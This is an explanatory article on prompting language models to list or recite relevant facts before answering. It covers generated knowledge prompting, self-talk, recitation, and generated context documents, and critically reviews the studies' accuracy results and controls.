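# Asking language models to list relevant facts before answering

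## What it means to ask a model for facts first

A language model is a program that continues text. Asking it for facts first means prompting it to write down facts relevant to a question before it answers. The statements it writes are the fact list. In the elicitation step, the model is prompted for the list, and in the answering step, it replies with the list in its input. In direct answering, the model replies without first writing any facts or reasoning.

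In *Language Models Benefit from Preparation with Elicited Knowledge*, Yu, An and Schubert (2024) asked Phi-3, a 14-billion-parameter model that Microsoft released the same year, whether a doorstop or a contact lens is less likely to share a material with a magnifying glass. Answering directly, Phi-3 picked the doorstop. It wrote that doorstops are rubber, wood or metal, while contact lenses can be a plastic much like the plastic in some magnifying glasses. The correct answer in the study's key is the contact lens, because the key counts the doorstop and the magnifying glass as sharing a material (presumably something in the frame or handle).

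The researchers then gave Phi-3 the question again and told it not to answer yet, but to "list specific facts that seem most relevant to answering the question." Phi-3 wrote five statements, including that magnifying glasses are typically plastic or glass, that doorstops are often rubber, metal, wood or stone, that contact lenses are usually plastic, and that contact lenses consist of materials like hydrogel or silicone. The researchers pasted the list above the question in a new conversation, and this time Phi-3 chose the contact lens, since hydrogel and silicone are neither plastic nor glass.

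The new answer matches the key, but the facts Phi-3 listed don't support it well. Phi-3 listed plastic as a material in magnifying glasses and contact lenses, which supports the doorstop, and it listed nothing about handles. The extra stage changed the answer, but it is much less clear that the facts caused the change.

### How a written fact becomes input

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, choosing each using probabilities computed from the prompt and the text it has already written. Its weights, the numbers set by training, don't change as it writes. A fact the model has just written therefore enters the calculation much as a fact the user typed would, apart from markers that show who wrote what. When answering directly, the model draws an answer *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*), where *x* is the question. When listing facts first, it draws a fact list *k*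 from *p*(*k* | *x*), then draws *y* from *p*(*y* | *x*, *k*). *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (Ma and Hewitt, 2026) uses the same two-stage notation for reasoning models, which are trained to write a long reasoning trace before each answer.

Listing facts first could help, even though *k* comes from the same weights as *y*. The usual explanation is that once a model has written out what it knows, it can attend to that text while answering. *A Reality Check of Inference-Time Context Augmentation Methods* (Yu, Heyman and colleagues, 2026) describes parametric knowledge, which is what a model has stored in its weights, as only implicit.

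There is good evidence that models store more facts than they readily recall. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the passage that leads up to it. By that test, OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts. But when asked about the same facts in ordinary questions, with varied wording and no thinking beforehand, they failed to recall 25–33% of them. Listing facts first could help a model recall facts it has stored, but not facts missing from its weights. A model prompted for facts it hasn't stored may hallucinate, presenting false statements as true.

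The request to Phi-3 was a zero-shot prompt, which contains instructions and a question but no worked examples. *How to Ask the AI* (2026), a survey of prompting from the user's side, gives the example "What is the capital city of Australia?" A few-shot prompt puts worked examples before the new question, and the model follows their pattern. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, wrote five examples for each of their tests. In one, the question is what a fox was looking for when it walked from the city into the forest, and the accompanying statement is that natural habitats are usually away from cities. The statement helps without naming the answer, and the researchers wanted the model to copy that pattern. Zero-shot prompts are harder for a model to follow. Yu, An and Schubert designed theirs for models trained to follow instructions,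 and they are unsure whether it would work on others.

The software that runs a language model can either take the most probable token every time or draw tokens at random according to their probabilities. Random draws produce a different fact list on each run. A user can answer the question once with each of several lists, then take a vote or keep the answer to which the model assigns the highest probability. Repeated lists can also help identify guesses. Pham and Tran (2026), in *Don't Pick a Winner*, had a model write down what it knew six times and counted how often each statement recurred, reasoning that guesses would vary more than known facts.

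The two steps can happen in one prompt, in two prompts, or in two instances, where an instance is a fresh conversation with a model, with no memory of other conversations. In a one-prompt design, a single message asks for both the facts and the answer. In a two-prompt design, one message asks for the facts and a second message, in the same conversation, asks for the answer. In a two-instance design, which the magnifying-glass example used, one instance writes the facts and a second instance receives them as part of its prompt. The technique also applies to writing tasks. In *Generated Knowledge*, a guide for practitioners, Kuka has a model list four facts about the Kermode bear, a Canadian black bear that is sometimes white, and then write a blog post from them. Kuka prefers separate prompts for the facts and the post, saying this yields longer text more reliably, but offers no measurements.

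### Where chain of thought and retrieval come in

Chain of thought is reasoning that a model writes out step by step before its answer, often in response to the phrase "Let's think step by step." Each step builds on earlier ones, as when a model works out a subtotal and then adds the tax. A fact list is a set of separate statements, and the model draws inferences from them when it answers. Yu, An and Schubert argue that chain of thought suits questions that need a series of inferences, while fact lists suit questions that depend mainly on recalling the right knowledge. They cite Kojima and colleagues, who found in 2022 that step-by-step prompting brought no improvement on two commonsense tests.

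The facts can be associated with the answer without implying it. Ma and Hewitt suggest that a model may more easily recall Canberra as Australia's capital after going through the country's major cities and the idea of purpose-built capitals, though Canberra can't be deduced from either. Spreading activation, the psychological theory that loosely inspired Ma and Hewitt, describes human memory in similar terms.

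In practice, asking for facts first is hard to separate from chain-of-thought prompting. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026) includes a chain-of-thought prompt that tells the model to "think step by step to recall the relevant factual knowledge", which is effectively a request for facts first. Reasoning models make the distinction even less clear. In *Thinking to Recall* (2026), Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues read reasoning traces on simple factual questions and found few derivations. The traces mostly listed candidate answers, recalled related facts or proposed searches.

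In one of their cases, the researchers asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash to name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning off, it wrongly answered Jitari Malla. With reasoning on, it listed the kings, in effect writing a fact list without being asked, and correctly answered Birendra. The researchers extracted the facts from that reasoning trace, deleted the statement that identified the tenth king, and gave the rest to the model with reasoning off. It answered Birendra again. When they replaced the facts with meaningless filler of similar length, it named the seventh king.

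Unlike a fact list, which the model writes itself, retrieval takes passages from an outside source, such as a search engine or a company's documents, and puts them in the prompt. This can supply information the model never learned, but it can also supply nonsense. Pham and Tran recall that in May 2024 a search engine displayed advice to add glue to pizza sauce, based on a joke in a forum thread. A fact list needs no search or document collection, but it can contain only what the model learned in training or makes up.

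The distinction between listed and retrieved facts can also be unclear, because a fact list pasted into a prompt looks just like retrieved text to the instance that answers. Yu, An and Schubert introduce their list as "some facts that are relevant to the question", which could equally describe search results. Some recent systems combine the two sources. Pham and Tran have the model write notes that confirm, contradict, supplement or connect the retrieved facts before it answers. They tested questions that a model could answer correctly from memory, but gave it retrieved text that was wrong. With Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model from Alibaba, a plain setup was right 8.2% of the time and the system with notes 67.0%. With Meta's older Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 12.0% to 32.2%. The system also attaches a learned confidence to each note, which may explain some of the improvement.

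*From Storage to Access* (Ying, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also starts from retrieved facts, but removes every one that contains the answer. One model writes the missing facts from its own weights, and a separate model, which the researchers did not train further, answers from the completed set. For Qwen2.5-7B, a small model from 2024, average accuracy across three tests that require linking several facts rose from 24.4% to 31.3%. This is close to a two-instance design, but the researchers trained the fact-writing model by rewarding it whenever the other model answered well, so a prompt alone might improve accuracy less.

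### Two kinds of test question

Most of the evidence comes from two kinds of question. One is the multiple-choice commonsense question, which asks about ordinary life. The 2020, 2021 and 2024 studies all used CommonsenseQA, which offers five options per question. One item asks what a dog needs aside from water and nourishment. Liu and colleagues' answering model, built on T5, a Google model from 2019, gave the wrong option "walked" a score of 0.55 and the right one, "lots of attention", a score of 0.04. When they put the statement "Dogs need attention and affection" before the question, the right option's score rose to 0.91. That statement nearly gives the answer, and higher scores on such a test may partly come from statements like it.

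A closed-book question comes with no options and no documents, so the model must answer from its parametric knowledge, which is what it learned in training. In one example from Calderon and colleagues, the model must name the band, Oasis, that gave its first concert at a club called the Boardwalk. The standard collections are TriviaQA, which trivia enthusiasts wrote, and Natural Questions, which consists of real Google searches with answers from Wikipedia. TriviaQA has become fairly easy for strong models. In early 2026, Ma and Hewitt measured OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 90.8% on TriviaQA and 57.0% on Natural Questions.

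Multiple-choice and open-ended questions test different things. A blind guess among five options is right one time in five, but a blind guess at a band's name is almost never right. Recognising an answer is also easier than producing it. Calderon and colleagues found that models did worse when a question reversed the order of the source text by asking for the thing mentioned first, but not when they could choose from a list. A method that helps a model retrieve a name may therefore not improve its multiple-choice score.

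### From self-questioning to recall

The idea predates chat assistants. In *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020) gave models of the GPT-2 generation the openings of questions, such as "What is the purpose of", let them finish and answer those questions, and added the answers to the original problem. The added text improved results on four of six commonsense tests, although human judges rated many of the answers that had improved results as unhelpful or even false. In 2021 Liu and colleagues replaced the question openings with demonstrations and had OpenAI's GPT-3 write its own short statements, a method they named generated knowledge prompting. In *Recitation-Augmented Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2022) had the model write a passage from memory, in the style of a source document, before answering. By 2024 models followed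 plain instructions well enough for Yu, An and Schubert to drop the demonstrations and divide the work between two model instances. The studies of 2026 mostly concern reasoning models, which write at length before answering whether or not anyone asks for facts, and examine why that writing helps a model recall things.

Two practical questions in all this work are when a fact list improves the answer and whether it matters how the prompts are split. Results on the first are mixed even for recent methods. Yu, Heyman and colleagues had models explain the background sentences of multiple-choice medical questions, without seeing the questions, and inserted the explanations one at a time. Accuracy rose for five of seven models, by 0.3 to 3.7 percentage points. For Llama-3.1-8B it fell from 53.6% to 49.3%, because 9.4% of insertions corrected a wrong answer and 13.7% spoiled a right one. On the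 second, the doorstop question suggests that the split can matter. When a single message asked Phi-3 for both the facts and the answer, it chose the doorstop again. When a second message in the same conversation asked for the answer, it wrote ten more statements and then chose the contact lens.

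## Sampling many short facts and letting the strongest one decide

In 2021, Liu and colleagues described generated knowledge prompting, which samples many short statements and tries each one separately, whereas Phi-3 based its answer on a single list about magnifying glasses. OpenAI's GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, writes the statements, and a second model, often the 11-billion-parameter version of T5, answers the question. The second model scores the possible answers once with the question alone and once with each statement added. The method then chooses the answer that received the highest probability in any of these attempts.

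### Five demonstrations and twenty draws

The prompt for GPT-3 opens with an instruction such as "Generate some numerical facts about objects," followed by five demonstrations and the new question. Each demonstration pairs a question with a statement. One asks how many wings penguins have, in the style of NumerSense, a test in which the model fills a blank with a number from zero to ten or the word "no." The accompanying statement is "Birds have two wings. Penguin is a kind of bird," from which the answering model must infer the answer. Under their guideline, the researchers exclude "Penguins have two wings" as a demonstration because it gives the answer away.

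The paper's own prompt doesn't quite follow this. In another NumerSense demonstration, the question is how many feet are in a yard, and the statement is "A yard is three feet."

The researchers wrote the statements for NumerSense and CommonsenseQA by hand. For QASC, a test of grade-school science with eight options per question, they reused facts that come with the dataset. For CommonsenseQA 2.0, where the model judges whether a sentence is true, they reused snippets from Google. Writing five examples takes little work, but each new kind of question needs its own five. Later prompts without demonstrations avoid this work.

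GPT-3 then draws 20 statements for each question by nucleus sampling. At each step, the software keeps only the most probable tokens, as many as it takes to reach a total probability of 0.5, and draws from those. The statements therefore vary without straying into unlikely wording. Each one ends at a line break or after 64 tokens, and the researchers discard blanks and repeats. If *g* stands for GPT-3's probabilities and *q* for the question, the elicitation step is

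*k*ₘ ~ *g*(*k* | *q*), for *m* = 1, …, 20.

### Scoring the answers

The answering model doesn't write a reply. It assigns a probability to each option on offer. The log-probability of an option *a* is a sum over its tokens *a*₁, *a*₂ and so on:

*s*(*a* | *q*) = log *p*(*a*₁ | *q*) + log *p*(*a*₂ | *q*, *a*₁) + …

A second formula rescales these scores so that the options' probabilities add up to 1, with the sum running over every option *a*′:

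*P*(*a* | *q*) = exp *s*(*a* | *q*) / Σ exp *s*(*a*′ | *q*)

Each extra token multiplies an option's probability by a number below 1, which puts longer options at a disadvantage. *Rainier* (Liu, Hallinan and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up that trains a small model to write the statements, averages over the tokens instead.

Now let *q*₀ be the question alone and *q*ₘ the question with statement *k*ₘ in front of it. The max rule gives each option its best score across all 21 versions and picks the option whose best score is highest:

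answer = the *a* that maximises [ max of *P*(*a* | *q*ₘ) over *m* = 0, …, 20 ]

In one NumerSense item, the model must fill in how many shells "clams have evolved to have." Given only the question, T5 assigns 0.37 to "no" and 0.18 to "two", so it would answer that clams have no shells. When GPT-3's statement "Clams have a bivalve shell" is placed before the question, T5 assigns 0.89 to "two". The method chooses the option with the highest score under any statement, and "no" never scored above 0.89, so "two" beat it. The statement contains no number, so T5 apparently connected "bivalve" with "two" once the word was there.

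### Large gains for an untuned model

Liu and colleagues first tested T5 without further training on the tasks. Adding the sampled facts raised its accuracy from 64.05% to 72.47% on NumerSense, from 39.89% to 47.26% on CommonsenseQA and from 44.89% to 55.00% on QASC. The NumerSense result was about six points above the previous best.

Fine-tuned models, which have had extra training on labelled questions, gained less. UnifiedQA, a version of T5 trained on many question-answering datasets, went from 76.74% to 80.33% on QASC. Unicorn, another descendant of T5, went from 70.2% to 73.03% on CommonsenseQA 2.0. On CommonsenseQA, UnifiedQA went from 85.18% to 85.34%, a gain of two questions out of the 1,221 in the development set, the part of a dataset that researchers use while building a method.

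These models date from 2019 to 2021, and newer ones have long since surpassed them. The controls are still useful, because Liu and colleagues put several other kinds of text through the same procedure. The table shows percent accuracy on the development sets, with a dash for combinations they didn't run.

| Text placed before the question | NumerSense, T5 | CommonsenseQA, T5 | QASC, T5 | CommonsenseQA, fine-tuned | CommonsenseQA 2.0, fine-tuned | QASC, fine-tuned |
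|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 39.89 | 48.16 | 85.18 | 69.9 | 81.75 |
| Random sentences | 68.5 | 21.79 | 49.35 | 85.42 | 70.37 | 82.18 |
| Continuations of the question | 70.5 | 42.51 | 55.83 | 85.34 | 70.92 | 82.61 |
| Self-talk templates | – | 45.37 | – | – | – | – |
| Retrieved text | – | – | 76.89 | – | 74.0 | 90.06 |
| GPT-3's own answers | 73.0 | 51.84 | 52.48 | 84.93 | 69.22 | 81.53 |
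| Generated statements | 78.0 | 47.26 | 58.32 | 85.34 | 72.37 | 84.02 |

### Random sentences and continuations

For the first control, GPT-3 wrote sentences without seeing the question. On CommonsenseQA, these sentences cut T5's accuracy almost in half, to 21.79%, barely better than guessing. The max rule probably made this worse, since any sentence that happened to favour one option could decide the answer. On NumerSense and QASC, though, the random sentences raised accuracy by about a point.

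On CommonsenseQA, the fine-tuned model scored 85.42% with random sentences, one question better than with generated statements. Its two-question gain with generated statements is therefore no evidence that they helped.

Continuations are a tougher comparison. GPT-3 was given the question and continued the text, with no instruction or demonstrations. On QASC, these continuations raised T5's score by 7.7 points, compared with 10.2 for the generated statements, so about three-quarters of the gain needed only related text from a large model. Continuations gave 3 of the 10.5 points gained on NumerSense and 2.6 of the 7.4 on CommonsenseQA, so most of the gain on those two tests came from asking for facts.

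### Templates from self-talk

Self-talk, a 2020 method by Shwartz and colleagues in which a model completes and answers its own questions, is the closest predecessor of generated knowledge prompting. Its templates vary by task, and each pairs the opening words of a question with the opening words of an answer. The model completes each question opening five times, adding at most six tokens, and answers each resulting question ten times, adding at most ten tokens. The method keeps only the answers, which Shwartz and colleagues call clarifications.

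In one example, a model must decide whether Brett or Ian took longer to find a job after graduating, when one of them had done an internship. The model generates a question about the purpose of the internship, then answers that it is to help people find jobs. This answer serves as a clarification, and each option's score comes from the clarification that makes the combined text most probable. The max rule of 2021 follows the same principle.

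With the best setup, self-talk lowered test accuracy on CommonsenseQA from 34.0% to 26.9%, but raised it from 63.4% to 69.5% on PIQA, a test about everyday physical tasks, and from 50.6% to 58.0% on MC-TACO, which asks about the timing of events. Accuracy on CommonsenseQA fell with every language model that Shwartz and colleagues used to generate clarifications.

Yet when Liu and colleagues kept the templates and had GPT-3 fill them in for T5, accuracy on CommonsenseQA rose from 39.89% to 45.37%. The templates therefore can't have been what limited self-talk on that test. The older models wrote poor clarifications, used them poorly, or both. Demonstrations beat templates by only 1.89 points, about 23 questions. Their clearer advantage is that they are easier to adapt, since a template for questions about people's motives doesn't work for questions about how many legs an animal has, but someone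 can write five new examples for almost any kind of question.

### Retrieved text, and answers in place of facts

Retrieved text gave mixed results, mainly because its quality varied so much. On the NumerSense test set, a system that retrieved sentences from Wikipedia and a database of general statements scored 65.10%, only a point above T5 alone and well below the 72.47% reached with generated statements. On the CommonsenseQA 2.0 test set, Google snippets did slightly better than GPT-3's statements, scoring 73.3% compared with 73.03%.

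On QASC, the "retrieved" text was the pair of facts that the dataset's creators had used to write each question, so T5's score with it is a rough ceiling for the elicitation step. T5 scored 76.89%. It missed almost a quarter of the questions, which better facts would not have fixed.

The last control casts the most doubt on the method. Liu and colleagues changed the demonstrations so that GPT-3 generated answers instead of facts, then sampled 20 answers per question and gave them to T5. On CommonsenseQA, T5 scored 51.84% with the answers, 4.6 points higher than with the facts. On NumerSense, QASC and CommonsenseQA 2.0, it scored between 2.5 and 5.8 points higher with the facts.

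GPT-3 could also answer the questions directly. Given five worked examples, it scored 71.58% on CommonsenseQA and 66.09% on QASC, while untuned T5 using GPT-3's facts scored 47.26% and 58.32%. GPT-3 did fall well short of the best systems, as Liu and colleagues stress, but those systems contain fine-tuned models. Someone who had GPT-3 and no fine-tuned model would have done better on both tests by asking it for the answer. NumerSense was the only test where GPT-3, at 60.5%, scored below untuned T5 with facts.

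So some of T5's improvement may be knowledge passing from a large model to a small one. A fairer test of asking for facts first is to have the same model write the facts and answer the question. When Liu and colleagues did this on NumerSense, GPT-3 gained 9.0 points from its own statements. *TSGP* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found something similar with a much weaker model, the 1.5-billion-parameter GPT-2 XL. Writing its own facts raised its score from 32.3% to 45.5% on CommonsenseQA and from 22.8% to 30.0% on OpenBookQA, a test of elementary science.

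### How many statements, and how large a generator

On QASC, accuracy rose with the number of statements, levelled off at 20 and then declined. Liu and colleagues suggest that larger samples contain more noise. The max rule makes this noise harmful, because each extra statement can raise a wrong option's best score but can never lower it.

The improvement depended heavily on the size of the model that wrote the statements. With T5 answering NumerSense questions, statements from the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 added 10.5 points, and those from a 6.7-billion version added 5.0. Statements from the 1.3-billion and 0.4-billion versions gave no significant improvement, presumably because small models' statements are too often wrong or irrelevant.

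Training can make up for some of that. Rainier, with 0.77 billion parameters, first learned to imitate statements from a 13-billion-parameter GPT-3, then received a reward whenever its statement moved the answering model towards the right option. On five tests it had trained on, Rainier raised the answering model's average from 55.07% to 60.36%, slightly above the 59.54% reached with GPT-3's statements. On four tests outside its training, GPT-3's statements did better, with 45.00% against 41.53%.

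In the other direction, smaller answering models gained more. The smallest T5 with GPT-3's statements matched the 3-billion-parameter T5 without them.

### Averaging, multiplying or taking the maximum

Liu and colleagues also tried two other ways to combine the 21 scores. One adds up an option's probabilities across all versions of the question, which is equivalent to averaging them. The other multiplies them, so a near-zero probability in a single version can all but eliminate an option. On QASC the maximum scored 58.32%, the average 56.26% and the product 55.94%. T5 alone scored 48.16%, so most of the gain came from having the statements, and the choice of rule made a difference of about two points.

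Taking the maximum can work better than averaging when few of the statements are useful. In the clam example, suppose only one of the 20 statements mentioned bivalves and the others left T5's scores unchanged. The average score would then be about 0.35 for "no" and about 0.21 for "two", so T5 would still wrongly answer "no".

A false statement can also decide the answer. Liu and colleagues' instructions for human raters include a sentence about how many outcomes "a game of chess may have", where the right word is "three", and the false statement "A game of chess has two outcomes". Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 versions of the question give "three" 0.80 and "two" 0.10, while the version with the false statement gives "two" 0.90 and "three" 0.05. The max rule answers "two", because 0.90 is the highest single probability. Averaging would answer "three", with 0.76 against 0.14 for "two".

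The rule measures how sure the answering model becomes after reading a statement, but doesn't check whether the statement is true. A false statement that names one of the options can make a model very sure. Human raters found harmful statements among those that decided answers. In the sample that Liu, Hallinan and colleagues examined for *Rainier*, which also uses the max rule, 420 deciding statements turned a wrong answer right and 246 turned a right answer wrong.

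The winning margin can also be tiny. One item says that golfers try to get a higher point total than others. Unicorn alone gave "true" a probability of 1.00, but with the statement "The player with the lowest score wins" it gave "false" a probability of 1.00. The question alone is one of the 21 versions, so "false", the correct answer, must have won by a difference too small to show at two decimal places. In another item, T5 gave "two" and "three" 0.45 each as the number of legs an easel can have. The statement "A tripod is a kind of easel", which has the relationship backwards, decided the answer by raising "three" to 0.46.

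Comparing probabilities from different prompts only makes sense if the model is well calibrated, meaning that it is right about 90% of the time when it assigns 0.9. Liu and colleagues didn't try untuned models on CommonsenseQA 2.0 because those models were poorly calibrated on it.

### Filtering the statements first

One remedy is to remove doubtful statements before the answering model sees them. In *Vera*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023) trained a model on about seven million true and false commonsense statements to rate a statement's plausibility from 0 to 1. They kept only the GPT-3 statements that it rated above 0.5. The answering model, a small version of UnifiedQA, averaged 60.45% accuracy alone, 67.44% with all the statements and 70.67% with the filtered ones. Filtering increased the gain from 7.0 points to 10.2, which suggests that bad statements had reduced the method's gain by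 about a third.

Anyone with a filter as good as Vera may not need the facts, though, because Vera can also answer multiple-choice questions directly. It rates each option as a statement and picks the most plausible one. Answering questions this way was its main use in the study.

Sun, Zhang and colleagues dropped the max rule and chose one statement in advance. They say they choose the statement with the highest mutual information with the question, a measure of how much more probable each makes the other. The usual formula divides the probability of the statement given the question by the probability of the statement alone. They divide by the probability of the question instead, which is the same for every statement, so in effect they pick the statement to which GPT-2 assigns the highest probability given the question.

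GPT-2 then writes up to 500 free answers based on that statement, and a similarity model matches them to the options in a kind of vote. The full system scored 49.1% on CommonsenseQA, compared with the 47.3% that Liu and colleagues had reported with far larger models. The two systems differ in so many ways that this comparison is weak evidence about the max rule.

### The idea on later models

The gains shrank once chat models arrived. *ChatGPT is a Knowledgeable but Inexperienced Solver* (2023) tested ChatGPT on 20 questions from each of 11 commonsense datasets, with about equal numbers that it had previously got right and wrong. ChatGPT described the knowledge each question needed, then answered again with that description in its prompt. This corrected 28 of 99 wrong answers but made 24 of 121 right answers wrong, a net gain of four questions out of 220. The study's explanation is that ChatGPT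 already had the knowledge, so repeating it added nothing. However, the descriptions averaged 136 words, and the test did not sample alternatives.

*ReasonLab* (Preet, Lin and Patel, 2026) is a larger comparison across ten multiple-choice tests. It tested a technique in which the model writes a background document and then answers from it. On eight model setups with reasoning off, including Llama-3.3-70B and Mistral-Large, the technique scored 1.1 points below asking the plain question, a difference that was significant on one statistical test but not on another. On four open models with reasoning on, from the GPT-OSS and Qwen3 families, it scored 2.95 points below, a clear loss. The study generated one document per question and deliberately left out methods that need several samples, so its result is stronger evidence against a single self-written document than against 20 short facts and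 a max rule.

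## Recited passages and general principles in place of short facts

The background document that Preet and colleagues tested in 2026 is one of several methods in which the model writes connected text instead of separate statements. Sun and colleagues introduced one of the first, recitation, in 2022. The same model writes a passage from memory and then uses it to write an answer, so the method works on closed-book questions, where the max rule would have no options to compare.

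### The tenth decimal of pi

Sun and colleagues illustrate the idea with a student asked for the tenth decimal of pi in a closed-book exam. The student has almost certainly never read the sentence "the tenth decimal of π is 5", but may well have seen the digits in order in a textbook. A student who can recite 3.1415926535 only has to count to the tenth decimal.

In training, a language model predicts the next token of ordinary documents, so it learns facts in the wording and order that documents use. An exam question asks for the fact in a different wording or order. Reciting a relevant passage first gives the model a task close to its training, and it then only has to pick the answer out of the passage.

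The researchers elicited passages with a few-shot prompt. For Natural Questions, they showed the model five questions, each with the Wikipedia passage that human annotators had marked as containing the answer. For TriviaQA, they compiled five such passages by hand. They then put the recited passage in a separate prompt, above the new question and some worked question-and-answer pairs.

A single recitation may not contain the answer. Asked when daylight saving started in the US, Google's UL2 wrote one passage about Britain, two that defined daylight saving without giving a year, and one that gave the correct answer, 1918. Sun and colleagues therefore sampled 20 recitations, had the model answer once from each, and took the most common answer. They expected right answers to recur because the same fact often appears in several documents. For example, the date Queen Elizabeth II opened London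 Bridge, 17 March 1973, appears on Wikipedia's pages about the bridge and about that month. This vote depends on several recitations leading to the same answer, whereas under the max rule a single statement can decide it.

### Two recitations for two-part questions

Some questions need facts from two articles, but a recitation tends to stay within one. For these questions, the prompt asks for "Recitation 1" and "Recitation 2". The model writes both in a single output, so the second can build on the first. One question asks in which New York "city" the director of the romantic comedy *Big Stone Gap* is based. Direct answering gave New York City. With recitation, the first passage named the director, Adriana Trigiani. The second was a short biography that placed her in Greenwich Village, the expected answer. Three attempts with chain of thought produced New York City twice and Manhattan once.

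Recited details can be wrong without making the answer wrong. When UL2 was asked whether the bands Local H and For Against are both from the United States, it placed Local H in San Diego, Los Angeles, Austin and Chicago in four attempts, and For Against in Los Angeles, Phoenix, Nashville and New York. At most one city can be right for each band, but all of them are American, which is enough to answer the question.

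### Passage hints

Voting works best when the recitations differ, but the random sampling that makes them differ also introduces more errors. To address this, the researchers sampled only a label for the passage, which they call a passage hint. A hint combines the section titles and paragraph number of a Wikipedia passage, for example "Child support — Compliance and enforcement issues — Enforcement — Paragraph #2". They removed duplicate hints, had the model write out the passage for each remaining hint using the most probable token at every step, and put the different passages into one prompt.

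This takes more than a prompt because training text usually leaves out the section titles. The researchers therefore first trained Google's PaLM for 10,000 steps on Wikipedia passages paired with hints and machine-written questions. On Natural Questions, PaLM scored 25.76% with direct answering, 28.70% with ordinary recitation and 32.20% with hints.

### Accuracy, with and without the vote

The main experiments use four models from 2022, all now far behind current ones. They are PaLM (62 billion parameters), UL2 (20 billion), Meta's OPT (30 billion) and OpenAI's Codex, a relative of GPT-3 that also handles code. The scores are exact-match percentages, so an answer counts only if it matches one in the answer key after minor clean-up. HotpotQA is a test of two-part questions. A dash marks a comparison that does not apply.

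| Test | Model | Direct answering | Chain of thought, 20 votes | Recitation, 20 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | PaLM | 25.76 | – | 28.70 |
| Natural Questions | Codex | 31.45 | – | 35.84 |
| Natural Questions | UL2 | 10.16 | – | 14.16 |
| Natural Questions | OPT | 14.97 | – | 17.84 |
| TriviaQA | UL2 | 48.73 | – | 53.42 |
| TriviaQA | OPT | 45.90 | – | 49.02 |
| HotpotQA | PaLM | 20.51 | 23.73 | 26.46 |
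| HotpotQA | UL2 | 16.99 | 17.68 | 19.04 |
| HotpotQA | OPT | 16.70 | 16.89 | 17.77 |

In these experiments, direct answering got one attempt per question and recitation got 20, so the comparison is uneven. For TriviaQA, the researchers also sorted individual attempts by whether the recitation contained the answer and whether the reply was right. The right replies add up to 45.70% of attempts for UL2 and 42.63% for OPT, both about three points below direct answering. The TriviaQA gain therefore comes entirely from voting over the 20 attempts.

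That may be slightly unfair to recitation, since a passage drawn at random is probably worse than the most probable one. A vote over 20 sampled direct answers would settle the matter, but Sun and colleagues don't report one. The HotpotQA comparison is fairer because chain of thought also had 20 votes. Recitation beat it by 2.73 points with PaLM, but by only nine questions out of 1,024 with OPT.

Most failures on TriviaQA came from the recitations or the vote, and a correct recitation led to a wrong answer in only 8–10% of attempts. For 21% of questions, none of UL2's 20 recitations contained the answer. For another 20%, at least one attempt reached the right answer but was outvoted.

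### Recited, retrieved and true passages

On the first 1,024 questions in Natural Questions, Sun and colleagues compared recitation with the top passage from BM25, a standard search method that matches words, and with the passage annotators had marked as correct. Codex scored 31.45% with no passage, 33.20% with the retrieved passage, 35.84% with recitation and 49.32% with the correct passage. The weaker UL2 did better with retrieval (16.31%) than with recitation (14.16%), and scored 41.02% with the correct passage.

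Recitation again had 20 attempts and the retrieved passage had one, so recitation's 2.6-point lead over BM25 with Codex is not strong evidence that it works better. The comparison with the true passage is more informative. With Codex, recitation closed about a quarter of the gap between answering with no passage and answering with the true one. With UL2 it closed about an eighth, so most of the possible gain from a good passage was still missing for both models.

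### Generated context documents

Yu, Iter and colleagues (2022), in *Generate Rather Than Retrieve*, dropped both the worked examples and the vote. They told InstructGPT, OpenAI's 175-billion-parameter model of that year, to "Generate a background document from Wikipedia to answer the given question." A second prompt gave the model that document and asked for the answer. In principle, the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* is a sum over every document *d* that the model might write:

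*p*(*a* | *q*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *d*, *q*) *p*(*d* | *q*)

Nobody can add up all possible documents, so the researchers kept only one, written by taking the most probable token at each step.

One document raised the score from 20.9% to 28.0% on Natural Questions and from 18.6% to 24.6% on WebQuestions, a set drawn from Google's search suggestions. The score on TriviaQA rose only from 57.5% to 59.0%. The researchers reported an average gain of 6.9 points, but the gains in their corrected table average 4.9. Accuracy also rose on two fact-checking tests, where the model judges whether a statement is true, from 77.6% to 80.4% on one and from 59.4% to 65.5% on the other.

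A generated document can also be easier to use than a retrieved one. For the question of which city had Zeus as its patron god, the retrieved passage mentioned that the ancient Olympics took place at the sanctuary of Zeus at Olympia. InstructGPT's document began "Zeus was the patron god of the city of Olympia", which turns the question into a statement and practically answers it. With a document like that, much of the answering happens in the elicitation step.

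Ten documents can cover more ground than one, but repeated sampling from the same prompt mostly yields the same content. Yu and colleagues got more variety by changing the worked examples:

1. They had the model write one document for every question in the training set.
2. They turned each question and its document into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the text's content, and sorted the vectors into clusters.
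3. For a new question, they drew five examples from one cluster, asked for a document, and repeated this with each of the other clusters.

On Natural Questions, at least one of ten generated documents contained the answer 66.2% of the time with plain sampling and 70.9% with clustering. A 3-billion-parameter model trained to answer from the documents averaged 57.1% accuracy over the three question sets with clustered documents, 54.9% with sampled ones and 55.7% with Wikipedia passages from a trained retriever. Generated documents gave higher accuracy than retrieved passages on TriviaQA and WebQuestions, but lower accuracy on Natural Questions (45.6% against 50.1%).

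Part of that deficit comes from the test. The researchers read 100 of their Natural Questions answers and found 51 that were wrong by the answer key, but 29 of those were due to faults in the data. Thirteen were for questions whose answers change with time, such as who won the National League's most valuable player award. The other 16 had overly narrow keys, such as one that included "Geoffrey Dyson Palmer" but not "Geoffrey Palmer".

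### Two-stage context generation

In *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering*, Su, Patwary and colleagues (2023) returned to few-shot prompts and voting, with a model of 530 billion parameters. A search tool first picks the ten training questions most similar to the new one, each with a Wikipedia passage of about 100 words. With these as examples, the model writes eight passages for the new question and answers it from each one. The most common answer becomes the final answer.

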